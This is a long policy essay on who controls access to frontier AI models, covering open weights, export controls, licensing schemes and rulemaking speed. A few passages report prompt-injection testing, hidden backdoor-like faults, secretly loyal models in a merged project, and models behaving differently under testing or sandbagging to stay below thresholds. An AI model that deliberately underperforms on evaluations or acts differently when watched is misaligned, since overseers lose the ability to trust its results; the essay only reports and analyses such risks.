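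Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier models, and that a world dominated by them would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. OpenAI sells access to closed models, but the worry about investment is reasonable, since a developer that spends billions on training needs to recover the money before a free equivalent appears. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that Ball misunderstood how markets create value, and recommended keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. A single developer can also do both, as Meta did in October when it published one strong model and kept a stronger one to itself.

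### Export controls before and after publication

Washington's response to K3 changed within a week. Notebookcheck describes reports on 20 July that the administration was considering restrictions on Chinese developers, including adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Four days later, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios was defending open models. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had wanted the restrictions as retaliation for distillation, and the industry had campaigned against them.

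The Entity List would have been a poor tool for keeping K3 out of the United States, because someone who downloads a published file sends the developer nothing. Commerce has a separate power over foreign technology that threatens American networks, which it used in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. A ban under that power could stop large companies from using K3 openly, but officials would struggle to find copies on private machines.

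Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right points, most obviously before a model's weights are published. The Commerce Department would first have to exclude weights from the exemption for published material, as it once did with encryption software.

The Commerce Department might already have the authority to restrict exports of some models that their developers call open. The exemption for published material applies only if people are free to redistribute it. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) pointed out that whether an open-weight model escaped the AI Diffusion Rule would depend on its licence. If an American developer's licence limits who may redistribute the weights, they might not legally count as published.

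None of this lets Washington stop a Chinese company from posting its own weights in Beijing. American officials have more influence over the chips used to train the next model. The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), limits Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if they report to BIS. The rule does not affect K3 but may delay its successors.

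Just Security argues that controls on American open-weight models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

### Are weights speech?

A licence requirement for publishing weights would also face a First Amendment challenge, a question the encryption cases left open. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mostly instruct machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law against distributing dangerous weights would target what the weights do. Courts have upheld such restrictions even on source code, which is far more expressive than weights.

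Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, describing language models as models of expressive activity with a strong claim to be "pure speech" themselves. If judges agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason for a restriction and to choose the least restrictive way of achieving its aim. A rule limited to models that tests had shown to be capable of serious hacking might survive, but a rule based on the number of training operations probably would not, because it would also cover many harmless models.

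Rozenshtein has the better argument about the weights file itself, but a judge could find that publishing the file is expressive even if the numbers in it are not. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme.

The Supreme Court set out the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Officials must decide within a short, fixed period. If they want to forbid publication, they must go to court themselves and prove their case, and the court must rule promptly. For model weights, this could mean a developer submits a model, officials have perhaps 30 days to test it, and the developer may publish unless the government asks a judge to stop it.

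The letter that shut down Fable 5 had none of these protections, although it concerned the use of a hosted model, not the publication of weights. If a court decided that publishing weights is speech, a licence without them would be easy to challenge. If the court decided otherwise, the protections would burden the government little, and developers would benefit from the deadline either way. The main difficulty is that officials might have to show a judge classified tests to explain why a model is dangerous.

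### Keeping Chinese models out of government work

The government has much more freedom to decide what it buys. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open-weight models as an alternative.

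The evidence for a security risk is mixed. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines does not have to send any data to China, unlike one that uses a Chinese chat service. CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would obey malicious instructions hidden in emails and documents, and none of the publicly known attacks worked. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to break than other open-weight models but less time than closed American ones. These tests cannot rule out a fault that a developer has deliberately hidden and that appears only in rare circumstances, which is a good reason for caution in a power station or a military contract.

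A ban would be hard to define. Developers can retrain a Chinese model on their own data, rename it and sell it inside another product, so a federal contractor may not know which model its software supplier started from. If the ban covers every model derived from a Chinese one, contractors will need records of how each model was made, but if it covers only the original files, a little retraining would be enough to avoid it.

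A ban would also raise costs. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An ordinary business that uses hundreds of millions of words a month would notice the difference. Contractors will therefore probably keep using Chinese models for their other customers unless American developers offer similarly cheap models.

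### Does restriction only move the risk?

Opponents of limits on American open-weight models argue that limits would mostly shift users to foreign models. According to another Just Security article, most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the money to build a frontier model, and many cannot afford to depend on closed ones. If American developers stopped publishing weights, the article argues, these users would build on Chinese models, and China's progress would probably not slow.

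The risk might even grow, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models it tested, which were closed. That comparison exaggerates the difference an American open-weight model would make, because users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model. But American officials can at least ask an American developer to test a model before releasing it, or to leave dangerous subjects out of its training data.

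The argument depends on a foreign substitute being available. Suppose that in July 2026 the government had forbidden an American company to publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Moonshot published comparable weights in November, so the ban would have kept this ability out of circulation for four months. After that, it would have affected only whose model people used. The delay would have been useful mainly if defenders had used it to repair their systems.

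Restricting American open-weight models that are no better than the best Chinese ones therefore makes little sense, but the displacement argument gives little reason not to restrict models that are clearly ahead. Restricting leading models might also slow Chinese developers a little, since they learn from American publications as well as from copied answers. The performance level above which restrictions make sense would change with every Chinese release.

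Tech Policy Press rejects a ban on open models but would require developers of both open and closed models to reduce foreseeable risks. The White House's voluntary framework does not do this, because it excludes open-weight models. An American requirement would bind Meta more easily than Moonshot, but it could also cover American companies that host Moonshot's models.

The people these rules are meant to protect are divided. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a criminal gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

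### Beijing between openness and control

The Chinese government has its own reasons to hesitate about open models. In July President Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and control over it. Openness has helped Chinese companies because foreign businesses adopt and adapt their models and supply the chips to run them. But criminals can also use a published model to attack Chinese companies, and foreign competitors can study how it works. As Chinese models approached the frontier, a debate began over whether the strongest ones should stay closed.

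Some companies had already begun withholding the weights of some models. According to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max in 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 2026 only through a programming interface, while continuing to publish other models. A company has less reason to give away a model that is good enough to sell. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* discusses how this could affect other countries' AI sovereignty, meaning their ability to use AI that no foreign company or government can switch off.

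On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

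| What a developer wants to do | United States, late 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Let foreigners use a hosted model | Usually allowed, but Commerce blocked it for two Anthropic models in June | Not covered |
| Install a closed model on servers abroad | No general licence for weights since the repeal of the Diffusion Rule | Licence needed if the model is on the list |
| Keep sharing weights that are already public | Exempt | Exempt |
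| Export listed technology as open source | No licence for publishing weights | Simplified licence |

The draft would let Chinese companies keep earning money from foreign users of their apps and APIs, while giving the government a say over who receives the technology itself. In June, Commerce did almost the reverse with Anthropic's hosted models. China's approach is easier to justify as an export control because the technology it restricts would leave the country, but it would not stop foreigners from misusing hosted models.

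Much depends on what "simplified" means. If companies only have to fill in a form, China will remain the main source of strong open-weight models. If officials can refuse or delay, they could keep the next K3 closed without announcing a ban. Chinese developers could also respond by publishing models before the final list takes effect.

*MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that companies must now register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Officials will so learn what companies plan to send abroad while still deciding what to restrict. The Lisbon firm can keep any Chinese weights it has already downloaded, but its access to the next version may depend on a licence from Beijing.

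## One authority or many

By late 2026, which models a firm in Lisbon could use depended on officials in Washington and Beijing and on a few developers, none of whom had to agree with the others. Critics of this situation disagree about whether one body or many should decide who gets access.

### Four arrangements

The most centralised arrangement is a single licensing authority, which must approve a model before anyone can offer it. China comes closest to this. Every AI service for the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, so review before release can coexist with a busy industry. But these reviews are partly meant to control content, and they did not stop Moonshot from publishing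 Kimi K3's weights worldwide.

Under a common standard, many gatekeepers apply the same rules. American law, for example, requires every bank to verify a new customer's identity, but each bank decides whether to open the account, and supervisors inspect its checks. If AI developers had a similar standard for trusted access, a security tester rejected by Anthropic could apply to OpenAI with the same documents.

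In July 2026 the White House considered an industry-run watchdog that could write such a standard. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The watchdog would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers pay for and which regulates them under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Fortune (2026) reported that the SEC would oversee the AI body too, because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such organisations.

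The idea already had support in the industry. A contributor to Lawfare had proposed it in April, and Google adopted it in June. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a version on 14 July, three days before news of the White House plan. Hassabis wanted independent experts to review models, using tests that government laboratories would help develop and the companies would pay for. The White House plan did not yet specify what the tests would cover or who would pay, and President Trump had not reviewed it.

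A watchdog of this kind could become a single licensing authority. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that most brokers cannot work without belonging to FINRA. Similarly, if Congress required certification to sell frontier models, the AI watchdog could shut a developer out of the market by withdrawing its certification.

Under a third arrangement, each developer decides who gets access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do through their trusted-access programmes. The White House largely accepted this in September, when six companies signed its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised internal controls and independent audits, but the government announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Earlier that month, Gadinis (2026) had argued in *Trump just explained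 why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. The companies accepted audits but kept control over who could use their models.

Under open distribution, a developer publishes the weights and users need no approval, but several parties can still have duties. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, would make developers responsible for testing, download sites for checking files and their origin, product builders for what a model can do inside their software, and users for deliberate misuse. It compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve alcohol all have legal duties.

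Under the essay's proposal, a government could block publication only if it were clear that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country. By July, its author had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition.

### Why the least cautious developer decides

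Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) make the main argument for deciding jointly in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the member who views it most favourably decides for all. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone views the action much too favourably.

Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that 20 developers could each publish it. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one publishes is

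1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%

If each developer has a 5% chance of making this mistake, the chance of a harmful release is 23% with five developers and 92% with 50. In general, if each of N developers has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance of a harmful release is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

This calculation assumes that the developers make mistakes independently of one another. The full model also assumes that they all want what is best for everyone and that none is biased towards or against release. Real developers make money from releasing models, which probably raises p. They also read the same papers and use similar tests, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If all 20 relied on the same test and it was wrong 5% of the time, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 5%.

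If everyone has a veto, the same arithmetic applies to wrongly withholding a beneficial model. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution that the others support. The table assumes a 5% chance of each kind of mistake and independent judgements.

| Who decides | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of withholding a beneficial one |
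|---|---|---|
| One authority | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of 20 developers | 64% | Almost zero |
| All 20, each with a veto | Almost zero | 64% |
| A majority of the 20 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Majority voting looks nearly perfect here only because the authorities make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed test, a majority vote would do no better than a single authority.

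A group can reduce the problem without a formal authority. Its members can share their evidence, or each can require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one of the paper's examples, a member of a group of four should act only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in an estimate. Members can also accept the group's decision even if they disagree with it. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February.

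National laws help less, because the country that views an action most favorably is the most likely to allow it. An American ban on publishing model weights, for example, would leave the decision to the most permissive foreign government.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in any group whose members act separately. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational people would allow for the curse, even without talking to each other. Companies racing to launch products are less likely to do so.

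*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably would not have. They suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. Ellsberg's case also supports protecting employees who expose wrongdoing more than it supports publishing model weights, since an employee can warn the public about a model without releasing its weights.

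### The danger of a single gate

A single authority would prevent some harmful releases, but it would give a few people power over everyone else's access. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines an extreme version, in which Western countries merge all their work on artificial general intelligence into one project.

Forethought, a research organisation, expects that merging the projects would reduce racing between Western companies. The effect on racing with China is less clear, because China might respond by speeding up. One project might be easier to guard than several, but it would also be a more tempting target for thieves.

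The merger would also remove the competitors that now have the skill and the motive to expose a developer's misconduct. Competition pushes companies to sell better models to more people at lower prices, while a single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would probably also work more closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power.

Forethought worries that merging frontier AI development into a single project would make a coup easier. Someone who wants to seize power normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but advanced AI might replace some of them. The leaders of a single project could keep comparable systems from their opponents. They could also secretly train the project's models to serve them, and few outside experts would be able to notice. Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, but it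 stresses how uncertain this is.

A licensing authority would be less dangerous than a merged project, because the developers would remain separate companies with their own models and staff. But the authority could still decide which of them could sell a model and who got it first. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June 2026 executive order poses this danger. The order lets developers and officials choose "trusted partners", but sets no criteria for choosing them and no limit on how long they may have a model to themselves. One law firm advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances of selection.

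According to Just Security, large developers may prefer this to general rules because they have influence with officials that smaller competitors lack. The essay doesn't show that officials have favoured anyone, but outsiders would struggle to tell because the administration has kept its review framework secret.

Independent testers could make favouritism harder, if they stayed independent. In November PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), about the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to the report, the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

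Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell a central project's models, and limiting the project's right to lobby or invest in the media. These rules would help, but the project could later ignore or repeal them. Competition from other developers is a firmer check because it does not depend on the project restraining itself.

### Denying access or preparing for it

Any authority loses its power over a model once people can get an equivalent elsewhere. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a strategy of denial, which would indefinitely keep models that could help cause a catastrophe away from terrorists and other malicious people. It would do this by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights, and building safeguards into the models.

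Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, replies that this confuses tracking the most advanced models with containing one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A government can track the most advanced models by watching the few companies able to train them, but containing an ability gets harder each year as training gets cheaper. The Diffusion Rule's threshold had the same problem. If a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, Toner argues, inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants but would end up watching anyone who owned enough soil.

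Toner proposes treating the lag between closed and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers could lengthen the buffer by testing for dangerous abilities earlier, or by keeping new models closed for a while.

Kapoor, whose 2024 paper on open models proposed the test of marginal risk, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan go further. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their earlier *AI as Normal Technology* made resilience the main answer to catastrophic risk. They object that denying access depends on a single barrier, which one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat. They also argue that it restricts companies that have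 harmed nobody and tends to rely on emergency powers that bypass the usual democratic checks.

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills are a useful test of these strategies. Anthropic withheld the model in April 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of a model in the same class that November.

| Strategy | April to November | After November |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Guard the weights, track chips, block dangerous requests and try to stop anyone from publishing an equivalent | Extend controls to the people and computers that could run the published model |
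| Toner's adaptation | Keep the model closed, teach utilities what to expect, put new defences into common software and plan for recovery | Rely on those defences and prepare for the next dangerous ability |
| Kapoor and Narayanan's resilience | Pay for security tests and rewards for finding flaws at hospitals, schools and power companies | Continue, since these measures work against any attacker |

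The strategies overlap more than one would expect from their labels. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that withholding a model briefly can help defenders, and Toner has found that many supporters of denial, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. The main disagreement is about what to do when the delay ends. Continuing denial would then require either China's cooperation or control over private computers, and neither was available in this case.

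Adaptation could fail too, as the backlog of unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has underinvested in resilience, partly because resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. Toner warns that adaptation may be too slow if several dangerous abilities arrive within a few years.

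For hacking, adaptation is still the better plan, because companies can repair software and the ability has already spread. The case for denial is stronger in biology, where a new vaccine can take years and a single attack could kill a great many people. Even there, governments can combine the two approaches by restricting the most hazardous unpublished data and requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Screening would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

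### Sharing access between countries

A licensing authority in one country cannot bind developers in another, so some proposals would share control internationally. The oldest precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities and inspected the rest, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

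An AI version would face the same dispute over who moves first. Either the United States would have to hand its best models to a body that China could help run, or China would have to stop training its own models before knowing whether the United States would keep its promise.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, placed fewer restrictions on the countries that already had the bomb. Other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return, they gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. Most countries joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb.

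In a similar bargain for AI, countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get guaranteed hosted access to them. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign users of two models within hours, so few would trust such a guarantee unless several suppliers in different countries backed it. Inspectors would also have a harder job than under the nuclear treaty, because AI methods are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan note that enforcing the nuclear treaty took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is difficult to make.

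Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, instead takes as its model Intelsat, which the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members invested in the system and received votes roughly in proportion to their share. The American member began with about 61% and later accepted a 40% limit on any member's votes. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. According to a Forethought podcast, the design is attractive because it treats advanced AI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project.

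MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly on developing AGI and to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Other members' votes might help with the second aim, but Forethought's single Western project would not. However, Intelsat's members all gained from a network that reached more countries, whereas a country with a lead in AI may gain more by keeping it. The United States would probably insist on enough votes to get its way, and China might stay out.

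*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes the least change. It would leave development to one or more companies under government safety rules, but encourage people worldwide to own shares in them. The companies would need stronger corporate governance, and foreign investors would need protection against a government seizing their shares. Bostrom calls the existing system an imperfect version of this model. He offers the model for comparison and is not very confident that it is best. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* adds that foreign governments could invest too, and reports Bostrom's argument that property rights are better tested than newly invented institutions.

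Shares in AI developers would spread profits more widely than they would spread access to models. A Portuguese pension fund with shares in an American developer would receive dividends, but it could not have restored a Lisbon customer's access to Claude Fable 5 in June. People too poor to invest would get neither dividends nor access. To guarantee access, governments would have to include it in the investment agreement.

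### Comparing the four arrangements

| Arrangement | Error | Abuse | Coverage | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single licensing authority | Fewer harmful releases, but a mistaken refusal affects everyone | Officials can reward allies and punish critics | Developers and sellers in one country | Equal treatment only if officials publish the criteria and allow appeals |
| Common standard | Gatekeepers can correct each other, except where the standard itself is wrong | Large companies may write the rules to suit themselves | Every company that joins or must comply | Applicants know the criteria and can try another gatekeeper |
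| Each developer alone | The least cautious developer decides | A company can favour its own customers, though rivals may serve the others | Only that developer's models | Criteria and appeals differ between companies |
| Open distribution | Nobody can reverse a harmful release, but users can correct many faults themselves | Nobody can cut off a critic or a criminal | Anyone in the world who can download the weights | Equal permission, but unequal money for chips |

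For hosted models, a common standard is the best balance between one authority and many. A developer can withdraw access after a mistake, which limits the harm from one careless gatekeeper, and a wrongly rejected user can apply elsewhere. An outside body should hear appeals, and people who do not work for the developers should help write the standard.

A joint decision does make sense before anyone publishes the weights of a model that is clearly more dangerous than anything already available, even if that requires a single authority. The curse applies in full in that case, and nobody can correct a mistaken release. The authority would need a narrow remit and court review so that officials could not use it to control ordinary models. It would still cover only the countries that accepted it, and a developer elsewhere could publish an equivalent model the next day.

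## How rules could be set quickly

A rule on access works only until people can get an equivalent model elsewhere, which in 2026 usually took a few months. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared the slowness of governments facing AI to that of Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Governments have faster ways to act, but most of these let officials explain less and give the people affected fewer ways to object.

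### How long each instrument takes

| Instrument | Who can use it | Time to take effect | Reasons required | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Commerce Department | 90 minutes in June 2026 | A legal basis, but in June no details of the danger | Narrow |
| Interim final rule | An agency with power from Congress | At once, though the AI Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to comply | A published explanation, and usually a good reason for skipping public comment | Narrow for export rules, otherwise full |
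| Executive order with a deadline | President | 60 days to design the June framework, then up to 30 days to review a model | None, but the order must rest on existing powers | Mainly whether officials exceeded those powers |
| Ordinary rulemaking | An agency with power from Congress | About 7 to 12 months, plus drafting | Evidence, and answers to public comments | Full |
| Statute | Congress and the President | No fixed time | None | Whether it violates the Constitution |
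| EU delegated act | European Commission | Normally three months after adoption, or six if lawmakers ask for more time | A published explanation | EU courts |

Courts can review export controls only narrowly because Congress exempted them from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets people challenge an agency's reasoning. A company can still argue that the Commerce Department violated the Constitution or, as Legion LegalTech did in June, that the department exceeded its powers.

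An interim final rule binds people before the agency has considered their comments. Commerce can use one freely for export controls. Other agencies must show that the rule concerns military or foreign affairs, or that they have "good cause" to skip public comment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe how unpredictably courts judge good cause. One court accepted a 2003 security rule on pilots' licences, issued more than a year after the September 2001 attacks, but another struck down a COVID-19 mask rule for travellers partly because the agency had not justified its haste.

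Their figures also show why ordinary rulemaking is slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review an important proposal. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 on a complex rule, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. Together, these steps can take 210 to 360 days, not counting the time officials need to write the rule and answer comments. An agency also needs approval to ask ten or more companies the same questions. Mark and Scher say this approval can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. Some of those steps can happen during the rulemaking.

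Congress has no timetable. A Senate bill on testing advanced AI went to committee in September 2025 and had not moved by June 2026, according to Legisletter's page on the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Congress can act quickly after a disaster, as it did with the Patriot Act, which became law 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. But if an AI model caused the disaster, people may already have copies of it by then.

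The European Union's AI Act includes a way to update its rules. The act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a regulation that it adopts itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object in time. It can also apply these duties to a single model without changing the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

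### The useful window

A simple subtraction gives the time a rule has left to work:

useful window = lag − time needed to set the rule

The table uses lags of four, seven and ten months. Four and ten months are roughly the ends of the range of estimates for 2026, and seven months separated Claude Mythos Preview from the first open-weight model of its class. The calculation assumes that officials start work on the day the closed model appears.

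| Instrument | Time needed | Window with a 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Hours | About 4 months | About 7 months | About 10 months |
| 60-day design period plus 30-day review | 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |
| Interim final rule with four months to comply | 4 months | None | 3 months | 6 months |
| Ordinary rulemaking at its fastest | 7 months | None | None | 3 months |
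| Ordinary rulemaking that takes a year | 12 months | None | None | None |

Officials rarely start setting rules on the first day. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and President Trump signed his executive order eight weeks later. Officials briefed companies on the finished framework on 4 August, when almost four of the seven months had passed.

### Making the rule before the model

A government can avoid most of this delay with a standing rule that is already in force when a dangerous model appears. Agencies go through the June order's 60-day design period only once, so the next model needs only the 30-day review. If that review takes place before release, it takes no time out of the lag, which most estimates count from release. With a four-month lag, the window grows from one month to four. The drawback for developers and customers is that every covered model, including the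 harmless ones, may come out a month later.

A standing rule can go out of date, and amending it takes time. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A new Commerce official would review this threshold at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. Any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Training becomes more efficient every year, so a dangerous model may eventually need fewer than 10^26 operations, and only Congress could then bring it under the act.

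*Radical Optionality* recommends preparing without restricting anything yet. Governments would require developers to report on their models, protect employees who disclose dangers, and build secure channels for sharing what they learn. Officials who already understood the models could draft a rule faster, though they would still have to wait out the comment and review periods.

### Why approval rules need Congress

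Mark and Scher argue that no American agency can simply require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan that would have moved electricity generation away from coal, because the Clean Air Act did not clearly allow it. Two years later, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher have no doubt a court would treat AI licensing as a major question.

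They also don't think the Defense Production Act would be enough, although President Biden relied on it in his 2023 order on AI. The Act lets a president secure supplies for national defence, whereas an approval rule would hold products back.

If Mark and Scher are right, the slowest way of setting rules has to come first. Congress must pass a statute, the agency then needs most of a year to write rules under it, and a change in the tests may start the process again. They therefore want Congress to exempt the agency from public comment, White House review and the paperwork law. The exemptions would let the agency act quickly, but they would also remove a way for outsiders to point out that a test is obsolete or that a rule happens to suit one company. Congress could instead let the agency act at once and take comments afterwards, with the rule expiring if the agency fails to answer them.

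Export control avoids part of this difficulty because Congress has already delegated broad power over exports, which helps explain why officials used it in June. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that if an agency lacks proper authority, the government will resort to emergency tools that are poorly suited to the task. It recommends that Congress create both a body to evaluate models and a narrow power to act on that body's findings.

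### Triggers agreed in advance

Officials can also act faster if they decide in advance what they will do. For example, if a model can break into a simulated company network by itself, a rule might require its developer to limit that ability to verified users for the first 90 days. When such a model arrives, officials only have to decide whether it passed the test.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a scale of danger levels for AI, modelled on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for biology laboratories. Government scientists and security agencies would define the levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the safeguards required at each level. They would publish the scale within six months.

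Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticise rules that apply to a model once its training exceeds a set number of operations. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, partly because it used more computing on each answer. They would regulate companies that spend heavily on AI, whatever models those companies make. Spending identifies the developers worth watching but cannot show which of their models is dangerous, so a sensible rule would require tests of the biggest spenders' models and base any further action on the results.

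Tests go out of date, sometimes within months, once most new models pass them. The FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to revoke an outside assessor's licence if technical progress makes the assessor's methods obsolete. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. A model that deliberately did badly could stay below any threshold based on its score. Evaluators who work inside a company and see how its staff use the model are more likely to notice this.

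The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that under the June order, developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the classified threshold, and that the public cannot comment on that threshold. Outsiders also cannot check whether officials treated two companies alike. The government could publish the abilities it tests for and the measures that follow, and keep only the test questions secret.

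Many of the necessary institutions do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for regulating frontier developers and concluded that policymakers still had to create most of what the proposal depended on, including definitions of the thresholds and organisations able to assess models.

### Powers that expire

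Even a good set of triggers will miss something, so most proposals add an emergency power. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that presents an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A licensed assessor that found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

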